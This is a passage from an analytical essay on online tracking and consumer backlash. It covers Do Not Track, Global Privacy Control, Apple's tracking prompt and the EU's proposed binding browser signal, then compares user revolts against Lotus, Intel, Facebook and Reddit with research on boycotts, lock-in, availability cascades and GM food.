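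Developers then found a simpler method. A browser could add a short line, "DNT: 1", to every request it sent, to signal that the user did not want to be tracked. This required no list that could be stolen or had to be kept up to date. FTC staff endorsed the general idea of Do Not Track in December 2010, and Firefox began offering the setting in 2011. But no law required the company receiving the request to act on the signal.

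The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a group that September to agree what a website should do when it received the signal. Browser makers, advertisers, academics and privacy campaigners all took part. It is clear what a do-not-call list forbids, but the group could not agree on what counted as tracking. If an advertising company saw one person read about back pain and later look at mattresses, privacy campaigners wanted it to stop recording the visits. Advertisers offered to stop using the visits to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting data to count views, detect fraud and do market research. Advertising networks also complained that a rule aimed at third parties would favour companies such as Facebook and Google, which learn a lot about people on their own sites.

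In February 2012 an alliance of advertising trade groups promised at a White House event to honour browsers' do-not-track signals by the end of the year. A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that this reflected Microsoft's preference rather than the user's, and the alliance told its members they could ignore it. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, agreed and added a setting to Apache, then the most widely used web server software, that discarded the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Other developers objected, and the project later removed the setting.

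Both sides had a serious argument about whether browsers should send the signal by default. The Do Not Call registry had survived in court largely because each household chose to enrol, so a signal sent by default was much weaker evidence of what people wanted. But few users ever change a setting, as Microsoft knew from its pop-up blocker, so if the signal was off by default, most people would go on being tracked without having chosen that either. Compliance was also voluntary, and advertisers could afford to honour the signal only while few people sent it, so the arrangement was bound to fail if the signal became popular.

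The advertising alliance left the W3C group in September 2013. Microsoft stopped sending the Do Not Track signal by default in 2015. The group closed in January 2019 because so few companies had adopted its work. Soon after, Apple removed the setting from Safari, partly because trackers could use it to help recognise a device. Firefox dropped it in 2025.

According to Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, the European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding in the late 2010s but lost to massive resistance from industry. Germany later passed a law recognising services that manage people's consent choices for them, but the ministry responsible then issued rules that let websites ignore those choices. By June 2026, the German data protection commissioner had certified one such service.

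### Global Privacy Control has a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020 by a group of browser makers, publishers and researchers, works in nearly the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding one line to each request. But California's privacy law gives residents the right to stop companies selling or sharing their personal information, and the state's rules require companies to treat the Global Privacy Control signal as a request to stop. Regulators had therefore settled what the signal meant before most websites received it. It covers less than campaigners wanted from Do Not Track, since a company may still collect data on its own site for its own use.

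California has fined companies that ignored opt-out signals. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022, and the health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025 after investigators found that its opt-outs did not work. In September 2025 the farm supplies chain Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million for several violations, including failing to honour the signal. These sums are modest for large companies, and when Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025, about 30 per cent seemed to disregard opt-out signals.

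Enforcement also has to change when people can't notice a violation. The FTC's phone registry began with a large number of complaints, but someone who sends the Global Privacy Control signal can't tell whether a shop has passed on a record of their visit. Investigators therefore have to browse the site with the signal on and examine what data leaves it.

Few people send the signal so far because the most popular browsers don't have it built in, so users must install an extension or switch to a browser such as Brave or DuckDuckGo. In October 2025 California passed a law that will require browsers to include a setting for it from January 2027. The governor had vetoed an earlier version that also covered phone operating systems. Under the new law, browser makers may leave the setting off by default, so users may still have to turn it on themselves.

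### Apple could withhold the identifier

Apple made tracking on the iPhone opt-in and enforced the choice in software, so it did not depend on companies honouring a signal. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a long number that apps used to read freely and that let companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Since April 2021, apps have had to ask permission to track users across other companies' apps and sites, using a prompt written mostly by Apple. If the user refuses, the phone gives the app a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

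Most people refuse tracking. Google, in a paper published in the German parliament's lobby register, cites research that puts the worldwide refusal rate at about 78 per cent. In Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* (2026), a study of seven EU countries produced for Google, the share of traffic that companies could track fell by 51 percentage points in Germany, 38 in France and 34 in Romania. The average fall was about 45 points, or 60 to 65 per cent of the earlier level, which implies that the trackable share dropped from 70–75 per cent to 25–30 per cent.

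Advertisers did lose something, but the most striking figure is misleading. The cost of each sale that Meta could attribute to its ads rose by about 73 per cent once the prompt had spread. If a shop spends $1,000 on ads that bring in 100 sales and Meta sees all of them, each sale costs $10. If people then refuse tracking and Meta sees only 58 of the same 100 sales, each appears to cost about $17, a rise of more than 70 per cent, though the shop's business hasn't changed. Worse targeting may well have raised the real cost too, but the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from targeting and how much from sales Meta could no longer see. Implement Consulting Group itself calls the result suggestive.

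A randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram gives a better estimate. It compared ads that Meta targeted using data about purchases on other sites with ads it targeted using clicks alone. Without the purchase data, each additional customer cost 31 per cent more. Meta told investors in early 2022 that Apple's change would reduce its sales by about $10 billion that year, far more than any fine a regulator had imposed on it over cookies.

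Apple also sells advertising, so the rule was useful to its own business. In a 2024 study cited by Google, 13 per cent of people agreed to Apple's tracking prompt for other companies, while 25 per cent agreed to the differently worded prompt for Apple's own personalised ads. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate, since other companies' apps had to put users through more requests than Apple's own did. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million that December on similar grounds. Apple disputed both decisions.

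### Europe's attempt to make a signal binding

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law that included a legally binding browser signal. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, Article 88a would have moved the cookie rule into the GDPR, required websites to let people refuse in one click, and stopped them asking again for six months. Article 88b would have required sites to accept and obey choices sent automatically by a browser. Sites would have had two years to comply, and larger browser makers four years to build the feature. News media were exempt, to protect the income that pays for journalism.

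In The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*, Mathilde Fiquet, an adviser at the European Publishers Council, did not expect the EU's plan to affect banners, because it kept the original consent rule, which she called "the root of the problem".

Google opposed Article 88b outright. It argued that people decide whether to accept cookies based on how much they trust each site, and that they will refuse if a browser asks them about every site at once. Its main evidence was Apple's prompt, which does not fit this argument well, because the prompt appears inside each app and people refuse it even though they chose to install the app. The Apple data fit a simpler explanation, that many people refuse whenever refusing is as easy as agreeing. Google puts the usual consent rate on European websites at about 70 per cent, but many of those websites' banners steer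 people towards accepting.

The economic part of Google's case came from Implement Consulting Group, which estimated that EU businesses spend €28 billion a year on display ads and earn €140 billion in sales from them. With a browser signal, it estimated, the same spending would bring in €90 billion to €100 billion, a loss of €40 billion to €50 billion. That loss is in advertisers' sales, not in the income of the websites that carry the ads. Some of it would also be a gain to other businesses, since a person who never sees an ad for running shoes may still buy a pair somewhere else. By its own account, the study leaves out how companies would respond. It also assumes that one click would apply to every website, whereas the Commission's proposal allowed people to choose by site and by purpose. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), a statement by the privacy group and its allies, blames lobbying led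 by Google for the resistance to the article.

Google's legal argument was stronger. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and a browser cannot explain what millions of sites will do with people's data, so general consent given through a browser might be invalid. But the GDPR sets no such conditions for refusing, so a signal that only communicated refusals would avoid the problem. Google also warned that websites would put up paywalls, and that an exemption for the news media would not protect news sites. An ad for running shoes on a newspaper's site depends on data from other sites, such as one about running clubs, which would not be exempt.

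National governments mostly took the industry's side. According to noyb, Germany, France and Poland pushed to delete Article 88b, and in June 2026 a draft from the Council, where the EU's governments negotiate, left it out. noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, said that governments that complain about red tape were now defending the cookie banner. noyb claims that manipulative banners produce consent rates of up to 90 per cent, when only 3 to 10 per cent of people want tracking.

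On 10 September 2026, 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations and others launched a campaign called "Kill the cookie banner". In an open letter described by Rijo (2026) in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, they called Article 88b the only simplification in the package that would benefit ordinary people. They asked the Irish presidency, which was then chairing the Council's talks, to restore it. Kill the Cookie Banner's *Take Action!* (2026) lists the email addresses of the relevant members of the European Parliament so that people can write to them.

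Nearly everyone who disliked sales calls wanted fewer of them, but people who dislike cookie banners may want less tracking or may only want the banners to go away. Lawmakers can satisfy the second group by having sites ask for consent less often, and the Council chose to do that.

EU ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they deleted Articles 88a and 88b, leaving the cookie rule in the 2002 directive. They kept some of 88a's contents, including refusal in one click, but cut the wait before a site may ask again from six months to four. They also listed six purposes that need no consent. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that these include counting a site's own visitors anonymously and measuring ads matched only to the page someone is reading. The second exemption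 addresses one of Google's complaints, that a browser signal would stop advertisers measuring even ads that involve no profiling. Tracking people from site to site would still need a banner.

Because the rule stays in a directive, each country would have two years to write it into national law, and those laws could differ again, as they did under the earlier cookie rules.

None of this is law yet. The Council can't begin negotiating with the Parliament until the Parliament adopts its own position, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. noyb reviewed them and rated 248 from the European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy. Two weeks before the Council's vote, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart. Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its position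 in February 2027. If the Parliament restores the signal, it will have to persuade governments that have already rejected it. Browser makers would then have four more years to build it under the Commission's timetable.

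## Why do some user revolts make a company retreat while others fail?

A binding browser signal needs the agreement of most EU governments, but people who object to one company's product only have to change its managers' minds. Sometimes that takes only days. Other revolts, some much larger, have barely changed the product. The table lists three retreats followed by three failures.

| Case | What people objected to | What the company did | The practice later |
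|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus MarketPlace: Households, 1990–91 | A disc of personal details for sale to small businesses | Cancelled it before release | Data firms went on selling household lists |
| Intel Pentium III, 1999 | A serial number that software could read | Turned it off, then left it out of the next chip | Came back on server chips only |
| Facebook Beacon, 2007–09 | Announcing people's purchases to their friends | Made it opt-in, later closed it | Announcements ended, but shops still send data to Facebook |
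| Facebook News Feed, 2006 | Gathering friends' activity on one page | Added privacy settings and kept it | Became the core of the service |
| #DeleteFacebook, 2018 | Personal data reaching a political consultancy | Apologised and limited what apps could collect | Advertising based on personal data continued |
| Reddit, 2023 | Prices that would close popular outside apps | Exempted a few tools and kept the prices | Reddit still charges |

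### Facebook gave way to the smaller protest

Facebook faced two user revolts within fifteen months. The first was over News Feed, which launched in September 2006. Before then, members had to visit each friend's profile to see what had changed. News Feed gathered the changes, such as a new friend or the end of a relationship, and showed them to people who could already have looked them up.

Members were furious all the same. Within 72 hours, more than 745,000 of them had joined a protest group that a student had started, according to Time. *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016) puts Facebook's membership at about 10 million, so roughly one member in thirteen had joined the group. Ten years later, Facebook's staff remembered a group of more than a million, which is higher than the reports from that week. News Feed probably helped the protest spread,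 because it showed people which groups their friends were joining.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first told members to calm down, then apologised three days after News Feed launched. He added settings that let people keep some events, such as a change in relationship status, out of the feed. InternetNews' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* pointed out that friends could still find these events by visiting the person's profile. The organisers were satisfied but declined to claim victory. Time reported no significant boycott, and Facebook gained members every day of the protest. By 2016 more than 1.5 billion people were using News Feed daily.

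Beacon, which Facebook launched in November 2007, told a member's friends what that member had bought or rented on other companies' websites. *Lane v. Facebook* (2012), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on the resulting lawsuit, describes how it worked. When a member rented a film on Blockbuster's site, Blockbuster sent the details to Facebook, which published them on the member's profile unless the member clicked on a pop-up that vanished after about ten seconds. Sean Lane said he had bought a ring on Overstock.com as a surprise for his wife, and that Facebook had told her and his 700 other friends about it, with a link that showed how little he had paid.

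Facebook retreated from Beacon even though only a small share of its members joined the protest. *About Face(book)* (Kirkpatrick, 2007) reported that a protest group had 68,000 members by 5 December 2007, out of 57 million people on Facebook, or about one in 840. The News Feed protest had been some sixty times larger in proportion to membership. Facebook had already switched Beacon from opt-out to opt-in at the end of November, and on 5 December it also let people turn the whole system off, according to *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* (Boulton, 2007). It closed Beacon in 2009 as part of a $9.5 million settlement.

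Unlike News Feed, Beacon depended on other companies, which could easily leave. *Facebook Responds to Pressure and Changes Invasive Ad System* (Ozer, 2007) reports that the uproar lost Facebook a major deal with Coca-Cola, an early partner. Leaving was much harder for members. Kirkpatrick expected them to stay because a useful network takes a lot of work to build and no new rival could quickly replace it. Another difference was that members who disliked News Feed still wanted to know what their friends were doing, while Beacon mainly gave shops free publicity.

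Facebook's retreat over Beacon was narrower than it looked. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who dissented in the case, noted that the settlement barred Facebook only from using the name "Beacon", and that the members' lawyer had admitted this in court. Of the 3.66 million people covered by the settlement, only the few who had brought the case received money. About $6.5 million went to a new privacy foundation with a Facebook executive on its board. The other two judges replied that, without the agreement, Facebook could have revived the programme whenever it liked.

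Facebook had little need to revive Beacon. Infopackets' *Facebook Class Action Lawsuit Prompts $9.5M Privacy Fund* says that Facebook Connect, which let people log in to other websites with their Facebook accounts, had already eclipsed it. Meanwhile, the hidden part of Beacon, in which shops reported their customers' activity to Facebook, became ordinary practice. Consumer Reports asked volunteers to download three years of their Facebook records and found that an average of 2,230 companies had sent data about each of them, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of businesses found handing tons of user data to Facebook*. The volunteers were probably more careful about privacy than most people, so the typical figure may be higher. The announcements that ruined Lane's surprise have ended, but shops could still report his purchases to Facebook without his knowledge.

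### Two companies whose customers had nowhere to go

In January 1999 Intel, which made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors, announced that every Pentium III chip would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would help confirm identities in online transactions and help companies keep track of their machines. According to the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), privacy groups feared that every website a person visited would receive the same number. Owners could turn the feature off, but it turned back on whenever the computer restarted.

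The groups called for a boycott of all Intel products and changed the company's "Intel Inside" logo to "Big Brother Inside". An Arizona state legislator planned a bill to ban sales of the chip there, The Newtown Bee reported, and a prominent Democrat in Congress denounced the chip. Intel agreed to work with computer makers to turn the number off at the factory. In April 2000 it decided to leave the number out of its next processor. In *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, McCullagh (2000) quotes an Intel employee who said the expected gains were not enough "to overcome the bad rep it would give us".

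Those gains were small. Software companies could have used the number to prevent piracy by tying a program to a single machine, but Microsoft told The Register (2000) that it had never used it and knew of no software company that had. Intel had such a large share of the market that it can't have expected many buyers to go elsewhere. Its source spoke of reputation and did not mention lost sales.

Serial numbers did return in a limited form. *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* (Lenovo Press, 2024) explains that Intel now puts them on server chips, where data-centre staff use them to identify faulty processors. In *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates* (2022), the Intel engineer Tony Luck proposed making the numbers easier to read on Linux and acknowledged the privacy concerns. He added that some desktop and laptop chips may contain the number too, but that computers on sale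 leave it locked off. The limit on personal computers has lasted more than twenty years without a law requiring it. It has done the industry little harm, because companies that wanted to recognise a device found other ways, including cookies, fingerprinting and the advertising identifiers on phones.

Reddit is made up of thousands of discussion communities run by unpaid moderators, and its users were about as captive as Intel's customers. Many of them read the site through outside apps, which fetched posts through an interface called an API. In the spring of 2023, Reddit said it would charge $12,000 per 50 million API requests. Apollo, a popular iPhone app, had made 7 billion requests in a month, so its developer, Christian Selig, calculated that he would owe about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year.

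On 12 June the moderators of more than 8,000 Reddit communities closed them to the public, most planning to reopen after two days. This was a stronger protest than joining a group or signing a petition, because it hid the posts that brought people to the site. But Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told his staff that the protest would pass, as earlier disputes had, and that it had not yet noticeably affected revenue. When some communities stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them. Most reopened within weeks. Apollo shut down on 30 June.

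Reddit exempted some moderation tools and non-commercial apps for disabled people but otherwise kept its API prices. In the last quarter of 2023 about 73 million people used the site each day, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay for access to Reddit's posts, reportedly about $60 million a year. Because Reddit was preparing to sell its data, conceding free access would have been much harder for it than dropping a serial number that no software used was for Intel.

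### Lotus before launch, Facebook after

Lotus, the maker of the 1-2-3 spreadsheet, and the credit bureau Equifax planned to sell MarketPlace, a $695 disc that would let small businesses choose whom to send advertising. The disc listed 120 million people in 80 million households, with addresses, ages, sexes and estimated incomes, according to The Christian Science Monitor (1990). Large companies could already rent such lists. MarketPlace would have made one available to anybody with a Macintosh, though Lotus said it would sell only to legitimate businesses. The companies also promised to remove anyone who asked, but they could not remove people from discs already sold.

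About 30,000 people complained, many by e-mail, according to Reason, or one for every 4,000 people on the disc. Some threatened to stop buying 1-2-3. Lotus and Equifax cancelled the disc on 23 January 1991, two months before it was due to ship. In the press release, reproduced in Forrette's *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database* (1991), Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi, was unusually frank about the reasons. He said that the product was "not part of our core business" and that a long fight over privacy would harm Lotus. He also blamed misunderstanding, and he was partly right. The Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991) described the disc as a record of people's shopping habits, which Lotus said it had deliberately left out.

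Lotus's critics stopped one way of selling consumer data but left its collection alone, and the trade continued. About ten years later, the three biggest U.S. compilers of consumer data gave evidence at a House hearing on privacy. Today people-search websites sell addresses, ages and relatives' names to anyone with a credit card, for far less than Lotus's $695.

The 2018 revolt against Facebook was also about strangers obtaining personal data, but by then the company's whole business was built on such data. In March, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users, mostly through a quiz app that collected information on the friends of people who installed it. Many users said they would leave, using the slogan #DeleteFacebook, and Facebook lost about $50 billion in market value within days, according to DW (2018).

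The results that Facebook published on 25 April give little evidence of the scandal's effect, because it broke only two weeks before the quarter ended. Quarterly revenue was $11.9 billion, up 49 per cent on the year before. Fortune (2018) reported that the number of people using the site each day in the United States and Canada had risen from 184 million to 185 million. The count at the end of 2018, which was 186 million, is better evidence.

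In a Pew Research Center survey that May and June, however, 42 per cent of American adults on Facebook said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26 per cent said they had deleted the app from their phones. If a quarter of them had really left Facebook, the daily count would have fallen by tens of millions. Some presumably kept using Facebook in a browser or reinstalled the app, and the question also covered nine months before the scandal. Still, many users seem to have taken a break or deleted the app without leaving Facebook for good.

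The anger eventually led to a regulatory penalty. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook a record $5 billion for breaking earlier promises about privacy, but the company still sells advertising based on what it knows about its users.

### Do boycotts work by cutting sales?

Research on boycotts suggests that companies fear bad publicity more than lost customers. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Companies that drew a lot of media attention were more likely to concede, especially if their reputation had already suffered and their sales were falling. He argues that a boycott threatens a company mostly through the coverage it attracts. King (2011) later found that continuing coverage made the disturbance in the market worse, while that disturbance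 had only a marginal effect on how much coverage followed.

King's sample can show that more coverage goes with more concessions, but it leaves out boycotts that no newspaper reported. Reporters may also be drawn to companies that already look likely to give in. And coverage alone isn't enough, since few companies have had more of it than Facebook did in the spring of 2018.

The best test of how online anger affects sales comes from the dispute over Goya Foods, a company that sells mainly to Latino Americans. After its chief executive praised President Trump at the White House in July 2020, opponents called for a boycott and supporters called for a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) compared online posts and news coverage with what households bought.

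The boycott drew far more posts and coverage than the buycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent overall and by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks because the new customers did not come back. In heavily Democratic counties, the boycott had a modest effect that lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Latino customers, who tend to vote Democratic and had the most reason to be angry, did not significantly reduce their purchases.

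Unlike the technology disputes, the Goya dispute was about politics, so some people bought more of the company's products to defend it. Computer buyers are unlikely to do the same in support of serial numbers. But the boycott's weakness probably applies to technology too. Switching to another brand of beans costs nothing, yet most of Goya's regular customers didn't switch. If people rarely leave when it is so easy, they are unlikely to leave a social network when that means losing touch with friends.

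King himself came to doubt how well boycotts would keep working. According to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, he suggested that as activists on both sides targeted more and more companies, a company might do better to "wait it out". Huffman took the same view six years later in a memo to Reddit's staff.

### What it costs to leave alone

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured lock-in directly in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked what it would be worth to students if the others at their university deactivated too. Real money was at stake, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

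| | Leaving alone | Everyone leaving together |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Students would need to be paid $59 | Students would pay $28 |
| Instagram | Students would need to be paid $47 | Students would pay $10 |

Economists would normally take the left-hand column as the value of TikTok and Instagram to their users. The right-hand column suggests that, on average, these students would be happier if the apps went away. Both can be true if the apps also make life worse for people who are not on them. For the average student, using TikTok with everyone else is worth $59 more than being the only one off it, and a month in which nobody uses it is worth $28 more than using it with everyone else. Being off TikTok is therefore $87 worse when everyone else is on it than when nobody is. For Instagram, the difference is $57.

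Bursztyn and colleagues concluded that active users of a platform can prefer it not to exist, and published the study in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025. They estimated that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if the app didn't exist. Students without accounts would have paid an average of $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have others leave Instagram.

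College students are probably an extreme case, since their friends are the same age, live close together and use the same apps. People might also adjust to being away for longer than four weeks. The dollar figures should therefore not be applied to middle-aged Facebook users in 2018, but the mechanism explains a good deal about that revolt. When a hashtag urges people to delete their accounts, each person has to leave alone, which is the situation in which students wanted $59. A pledge that took effect only once enough of someone's friends had signed would have been much closer to the situation in the other column.

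### Do people not care, or have they given up?

People often say they worry about their personal data and then hand it over for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. The simplest explanation is that worry is easy to express and people don't mind much. Companies tend to favour this explanation. When Equifax's president announced the end of MarketPlace, he cited a company-sponsored survey in which consumers were willing to trade their information for benefits they clearly understood.

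Draper and Turow explain the same behaviour differently in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They see doing nothing as a rational response when people expect to fail, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage this feeling of powerlessness. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said the feeling can also discourage people from acting together, but she left open whether companies create it deliberately. The article offers a framework, so other evidence is needed to show how common resignation is.

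Surveys of concern cannot show whether users are indifferent or resigned, since indifferent people may claim to worry and resigned people really do. Watching people accept a service's terms doesn't help either, because indifferent and resigned people both accept them. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving some people better reason to believe that protecting themselves works. Suppose a social network offered the same opt-out switch to two randomly chosen groups, and truthfully told only one that outside auditors had confirmed that the switch stopped data collection. Indifferent people would ignore the switch in both groups. If people are resigned, many more should use it in the group told about the audit. Charging for the switch, perhaps a dollar a month, would then show how much they care.

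Nobody seems to have run quite that test, but some of the evidence on tracking comes close. When Apple gave people an effective way to refuse tracking with one tap, most refused. That is hard to explain if people are indifferent, though a tap takes so little effort that even a faint preference would be enough to make them refuse. The rush to join the Do Not Call registry is stronger evidence, because enrolling took more effort. Outright resignation may also be fairly rare. Among the German shoppers surveyed about a cookie notice, only about one in eight thought the site would track them whatever they clicked.

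On balance, resignation explains more than indifference does, because people have tended to act when a remedy was easy and they believed in it. But it does not explain everything. The students in the TikTok experiment knew what they wanted and how to close an account, so neither indifference nor resignation describes them well. They stayed because leaving would have hurt them more than their staying hurt anyone else. Similarly, someone in 2018 could hold strong views about Facebook, believe that deleting their account would work, and still keep it because their grandchildren's photographs were there.

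### Which conditions made companies retreat?

The number of objectors is a poor guide to whether a company will retreat. Facebook ignored most of what one in thirteen of its members demanded in 2006, but gave way to one in 840 the following year. Lotus cancelled a product after complaints from one in 4,000 of the people listed in it. Even the Reddit moderators, who could shut down much of the site, got only exemptions.

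The product's value to the company seems to matter far more. Lotus gave up a sideline that had not yet gone on sale, and Intel gave up a number that software makers did not use. Reddit was defending a new source of income, and Facebook in 2018 was defending the data that nearly all its revenue came from. But this explanation relies partly on hindsight. When Zuckerberg apologised for News Feed, it was three days old and earned nothing. It looks indispensable today because he kept it, and if he had withdrawn it, it might now seem minor. Testing the explanation properly requires knowing what managers expected a feature to earn before the protest began. Manzi and the Intel employee both described this kind of calculation, which is better evidence than the later fortunes of their products.

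The pairs also give some support to a second condition, that somebody important to the company could easily leave. Coca-Cola could drop Beacon, and spreadsheet buyers could choose a rival to 1-2-3. By contrast, most advertisers stayed with Facebook in 2018, and users of Facebook and Reddit were locked in. Intel fits less well because few of its customers had a real alternative, although it did need computer makers to help turn off the serial number.

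The protest against News Feed, like all three retreats, began before people had come to rely on the product, so speed doesn't distinguish the successful revolts from the failed ones.

These six cases can't show how often revolts succeed, since they were chosen to include three successes and three failures. Companies may also have ignored many now-forgotten protests about minor features. A better study would select cases before their outcomes were known. For example, it could take every petition against a technology company that passed 10,000 signatures in a given year and follow each one for a decade. King's collection of boycotts comes closer to this, though it includes only those that newspapers reported.

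Such a study would still miss some of the effect. When Intel designed the successor to the Pentium III, a committee heard objections from its own marketing, privacy and engineering staff and dropped the serial number before any outsider protested about the new chip. The decision became public only because an employee talked to a reporter. Other companies have presumably abandoned features for the same reason without anyone finding out.

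## Does public anger track real harm?

Public anger was a good guide to the harm of telemarketing, because the intrusion itself was the harm and the people who suffered it knew. Other technologies are harder to judge. The main objection to relying on backlash is that people react to what is visible, new and annoying, whether or not it is dangerous. Genetically modified food in Europe comes close to being a safe product with all three traits, and lead in petrol comes close to being a very dangerous product with none of them.

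### How an outcry can feed itself

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) how alarm can grow out of proportion to a danger. They start from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The shortcut is a sensible way to save time, but it goes wrong when the examples come from other people who are using it too.

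One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers built beside a chemical dump. Suppose that after some newspaper reports, residents A and B say the dump is causing cancer. C has doubts but agrees aloud to avoid seeming stupid or callous. D hears three worried neighbours, doesn't know that C is pretending, and concludes that they can't all be wrong. D has learned from others (an informational cascade), while C has protected a reputation (a reputational cascade). Both add to the alarming talk, which makes the danger easier to call to mind, and each person who hides their doubts leaves the next with less reason to doubt. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade.

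Small differences between people can decide whether a cascade of complaints happens. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a model in which each person acts once a certain number of others have. Suppose ten residents live near a dump. One will complain unprompted, another once one person has complained, another once two have, and so on up to nine, so all ten end up complaining. If the second resident instead waits for two complaints, the first complains and nobody follows. The dump is the same in both cases, so the size of an outcry can reveal very little about the danger.

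One clear numerical example is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, and the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. By then schools had dropped apples from their lunches, and growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million in six months.

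Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that some scientists thought the case against Alar was sound. One limit of their theory is that justified alarms spread in the same way as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns that raise alarm often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and they note that the same process can lead people to dismiss a grave danger because nobody around them seems worried. Their theory therefore gives reason to distrust public calm as well as public alarm.

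### Who expects to lose

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) that people usually frame disputes over new technologies as being about health, morals or the environment. These concerns are legitimate, but unacknowledged economic worries often lie behind them. Tension rises when people think a few will get the benefits while the risks are spread more widely.

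Mechanical refrigeration alarmed the ice industry in the nineteenth century and set off arguments about its safety. The ice trade had an obvious motive to object, but the danger was real, because early refrigerators used poisonous gases that could leak.

The two accounts imply different remedies. Better information should calm people who have misjudged a risk, so Kuran and Sunstein propose more peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks. The same information will change little if people object to who gains.

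### Genetically modified food in Europe

British shoppers did not reject genetically modified (GM) food at first. In the mid-1990s two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée for about 18 per cent less than ordinary purée, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Two things changed in 1996. After years of official assurances that beef was safe, the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. American soya also began to arrive with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could no longer tell which they were eating.

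The outcry over GM food came in February 1999, when about 20 scientists publicly backed Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had said on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. He had not yet published the work. Durant and Lindsey (2000) studied the coverage for Parliament's science office in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*. They found that GM food led the national news for eight to ten days. Political reporters wrote roughly a third of the news articles and science reporters roughly a tenth. Public opinion moved from cautious approval in 1996 to sceptical disapproval by late 1999.

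Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and then every other large chain promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand food. Tesco acted after a survey found that one in four customers wanted GM products off the shelves. FWi's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* reported its technical director as saying that customers saw "no new benefits" in them. Like Lotus with its disc of household data, the supermarkets gave up something worth little to them. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro attribute much of the British campaign's success to the structure of the food industry, and note that a similar American movement had a negligible effect.

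European governments went further. In June 1999, five of them declared that they would block new GM approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no GM food between April 1998 and May 2004. The European Commission denied that there was a general halt, but a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO, 2006). Compulsory labelling took effect in April 2004, and the next month the Commission approved a canned sweetcorn that had to carry a GM label.

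No good evidence emerged that GM food harmed people's health. The Royal Society reviewed Pusztai's experiments in 1999 and found them badly flawed. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The Academies also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food for twenty years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it, and found no pattern suggesting that the food caused disease. Such comparisons could miss a small effect but would probably have shown a large one.

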